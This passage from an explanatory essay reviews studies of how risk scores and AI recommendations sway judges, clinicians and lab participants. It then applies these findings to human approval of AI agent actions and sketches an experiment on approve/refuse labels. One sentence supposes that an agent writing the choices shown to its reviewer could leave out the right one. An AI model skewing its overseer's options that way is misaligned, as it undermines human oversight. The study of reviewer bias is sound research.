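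From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers received the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, 45% of people with a new-crime score of 5 received a signature bond when the commissioner had the tool, compared with 58% without it. But 28% of people in hearings with the tool went on to commit a new crime, compared with 27% in hearings without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

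*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from the same trial. The table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Recommendation | Decisions that matched it, unseen | Decisions that matched it, seen |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
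| Both | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

Commissioners' decisions matched 70% of the recommendations they never saw, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that recommendations influence decisions. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points.

Accuracy is harder to measure. If a commissioner sets cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have behaved well on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues got around this by comparing the two halves of the trial. Let N be the share of all arrested people who would behave well on a signature bond. Then

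share given bail needlessly = N − share given a signature bond who behaved well

N is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves, apart from chance, so subtracting one half from the other cancels it and leaves the change in needless bail. The recommendations did not significantly change needless bail or the overall error rate. Always following the tool would have led to worse decisions than the commissioners made, largely because it would have required bail from people who didn't need it.

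The trial is good evidence of how much the tool changed decisions, but a poor test of whether people can use good advice well. Griffin and colleagues think that the tool distinguished poorly between higher-risk and lower-risk people in Dane County and that bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that about 95% of people would have behaved the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

### Recommendations that protect the judge

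Virginia introduced a risk score for nonviolent offenders statewide in 2002. For defendants in the lowest-risk quarter, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative to jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges followed this recommendation in 44% of cases. To isolate its effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

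Judges appeared to use the scores less over the years, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges didn't find them useful. Judges could also easily ignore the box. They had to justify in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines, but the guidelines allowed both the alternative and the ordinary sentence. In the published version (2024), Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges had aims besides preventing crime. For instance, judges were lenient towards young defendants, although youth raises the risk score considerably.

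Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet after its introduction people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Judges seem to have treated the absence of a warning as support for leniency. Several told the researchers that they could use a low score to defend their decision if the person reoffended.

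The effect was larger in Kentucky, where judges already had a prediction of each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common in cases near the cut-off. The new policy also told judges to consider the prediction, which could have caused some of the change. Albright therefore estimated how often judges had already used the prediction (in about 80% of cases) and adjusted for the rest.

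In minor cases with no risk factors, where the prediction gave judges no new information, lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright argues that a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a bad outcome onto whoever designed it. The data fit this explanation but don't measure what judges were thinking. They show that "modest effects" is too general a description, and that a recommendation can have a large effect beyond that of the information behind it.

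### Moving towards advice without becoming more accurate

Anchoring means starting from a suggested answer and adjusting too little. A simple model treats the final estimate as a mixture:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

Suppose a reviewer would put a risk at 30%, sees a score of 60% and gives it half the weight (w = 0.5). The final estimate is 45%. If the true risk is 50%, the reviewer's error shrinks from 20 points to 5. If the true risk is 20%, the error grows from 10 points to 25. When the two cases are equally common, the average error is 15 points with or without the score, even though the score changes every estimate.

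Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a related pattern with word puzzles. Their 290 participants decided whether a given theme was present among 16 words, and some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Those participants were more willing to say the theme was present than participants without AI help (their response criterion, c, was lower by 0.19, or by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation). Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on c.

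Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but the recommendations may have partly corrected an existing bias, because the baseline c in their model was 1.16, a strong leaning towards "no". The result also isn't direct proof of anchoring, because c measures readiness to say "present", not readiness to agree with the AI system.

Laboratory experiments with actual crime-risk scores have also had mixed results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one experiment in which people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the score, and another in which seeing the scores made people's predictions more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm's.

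Advice could also change which evidence a reviewer checks. In the invoice case, a reviewer who sees the label "Approve: recipient is on the approved list" might check the list, where the auditor's name does appear. A reviewer who sees "Refuse: file contains raw rows" might open report.csv instead. Both would have checked something and could feel equally careful. This is plausible, but none of these experiments recorded which evidence people opened.

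### Why judges may resist advice

Expertise gives judges information that a risk score leaves out, but not all of them use it well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an out-of-state address predicted little.

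Ample time is a less convincing explanation, since judges often decide bail in minutes. Time does seem to matter in the laboratory, though. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people saw an AI prediction of a student's performance before giving their own. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants moved further from wrong predictions when they had longer to decide.

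Incentives probably matter more. A participant paid for accuracy has little reason to reject advice unless they doubt it's accurate, whereas a judge also weighs guilt, youth and public reaction. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) adds that a score that misrepresents risk can damage the legitimacy of the officials who use it. Someone supervising their own agent usually wants the task finished, so they may readily accept a recommendation to approve but resist one to refuse. Judges' independence from risk scores is therefore weak evidence that people will answer permission prompts independently.

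### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts automatic acceptance. Mitchell and colleagues propose a version for AI agents in which people record their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites that work as evidence that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

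However, *AI Watchdog* also cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence risk in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The methods worked particularly poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Mastrianni and colleagues' own experiment helps explain why an early answer can either help or hurt. They asked 35 trauma clinicians whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In half of the 12 cases, a recommendation on each treatment appeared after the spoken case report ended, and three-quarters of these recommendations were right. Clinicians didn't have to answer before the recommendations appeared, but most did. The table is calculated from the counts for clinicians who were still working on the case when the recommendation appeared.

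| Clinician's answer beforehand | Recommendation | Ended up agreeing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 15 of 66 (23%) |
| Right | Wrong | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| None yet | Wrong | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Clinicians who had already reached the right answer rarely gave it up for bad advice, but more than three-quarters of those with a wrong answer kept it despite good advice. The 12 undecided cases may also have been harder, so the early answer may not fully explain the low figure of 6%. Mastrianni and colleagues note that forcing methods can make people accept less advice, right or wrong. That would change a reviewer's response bias without improving their sensitivity.

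Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, applied the method to decisions about AI agents. A skill is an add-on that gives an agent instructions and stays in effect until the user removes it. Students in two university courses inspected three skills, including one that let the agent act without asking for consent each time. The students recommended approving, changing or rejecting each skill, then ran a security scanner and revised their answers.

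The 11 students who completed both surveys reported more confidence afterwards. But all students worked in the same order, so the pilot can't show whether deciding first helped. The scanner also identified a real risk in every skill, so students never had to resist a wrong result. The activity took two class sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Such careful review might suit installing an add-on, but it would hardly suit a prompt that appears dozens of times an hour.

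### Showing alternatives instead of one option

Another group in Benk and Miller's experiment could explore alternative interpretations of the puzzle alongside the recommendation. Their response bias still shifted, with c 0.21 lower than for people without AI help, about the same as with a recommendation alone. A further group explored the evidence and its uncertainties without any recommendation. Their c was only 0.09 lower, a difference that could be due to chance, and their sensitivity improved the most between the practice and test rounds.

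People without a recommendation took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds for those who had only a recommendation, and their overall accuracy was no better.

For report.csv, a screen could offer "send totals only", "send this file" and "ask the user", with none preselected. The reviewer would then see that refusing the email needn't mean abandoning the task. But if the agent wrote all the options, it could leave out the right one.

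### Describing without a verdict

A screen can also present information and leave the verdict to the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues' ledger showed an action's consequence without a verdict, but their study did not test a version that included one.

Mastrianni and colleagues did compare the two approaches, using a summary of the patient's condition instead of a predicted consequence. Compared with no AI support, the odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high with the summary alone (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98), so the summary may not have helped. They were 1.80 times as high when a recommendation was added (1.21 to 2.70). The direct comparison between the two displays was inconclusive.

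Part of the apparent advantage must come from something other than the recommendations. Among the final answers that clinicians chose before any recommendation appeared, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations, compared with 55% at the same stage in the cases with the summary alone. Recommendations later led some clinicians to replace wrong answers, which raised the accuracy of the remaining ones, but there were too few such changes to explain the whole gap.

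Neither display significantly changed how long clinicians took. They preferred having recommendations to having no AI support, but while 18 said they had considered the recommendations, 12 ignored them. Some worried about the legal consequences of going against the system. Leaving out the recommendation would remove that pressure, but might also lead to fewer correct decisions.

### Delaying the advice

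A delay gives people time to think without requiring them to record an answer. But in 134 of 408 decisions in the trauma experiment, clinicians had moved on before the recommendation appeared. An approval screen could prevent this by disabling its buttons until the advice arrives, but a reviewer with 50 requests and a ten-second delay on each would spend more than eight minutes waiting.

When time is short, it can be better to show advice before the reviewer decides. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they got advice first than when they got it after an initial decision. In another experiment, people who received advice after their own decision were more likely to accept it when they had more time. Reviewers therefore need enough time to reconsider when a warning comes after their decision.

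### The missing experiment on agent approvals

No known experiment adds an approve, deny or risk label to an AI agent's approval request and measures how people's decisions change. Yan's experiment is the closest, but none of its prompts included a verdict. A direct test would pair each recommendation with both safe and unsafe actions.

| | Safe action | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | "Approve" | "Refuse" |
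| Wrong recommendation | "Refuse" | "Approve" |
| No recommendation | No label | No label |

The action, its details and the user's instructions would stay the same down each column. Comparing the rows for unsafe actions would show how many mistakes good advice prevents and how many bad advice causes. Suppose reviewers approve 40% of unsafe actions without a label, 15% when the label says "refuse" and 70% when it says "approve". If the adviser correctly labels a share q of unsafe actions, then

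unsafe approval rate = 0.15q + 0.70(1 − q)

This is below 40% only if q is greater than about 55% (0.30 / 0.55). A similar calculation for safe actions would show how much useful work is prevented by wrong "refuse" labels.

The formula assumes that people respond to a label in the same way however reliable the adviser is. The vehicle experiments cast doubt on this, so different groups should have advisers of different reliability. Unsafe requests should also be rare, as they are in ordinary use. If each reviewer saw only one unsafe request, researchers would need about 173 reviewers per row to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe approvals from 40% to 55%.

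The software should also record which files and rules each reviewer opens, to test whether a label changes where they look for evidence. The "no recommendation" condition needs two versions, one for reviewers who never see labels and one for unlabelled requests mixed in with labelled ones, because the evidence from Virginia's judges suggests that people may read a missing warning as advice.
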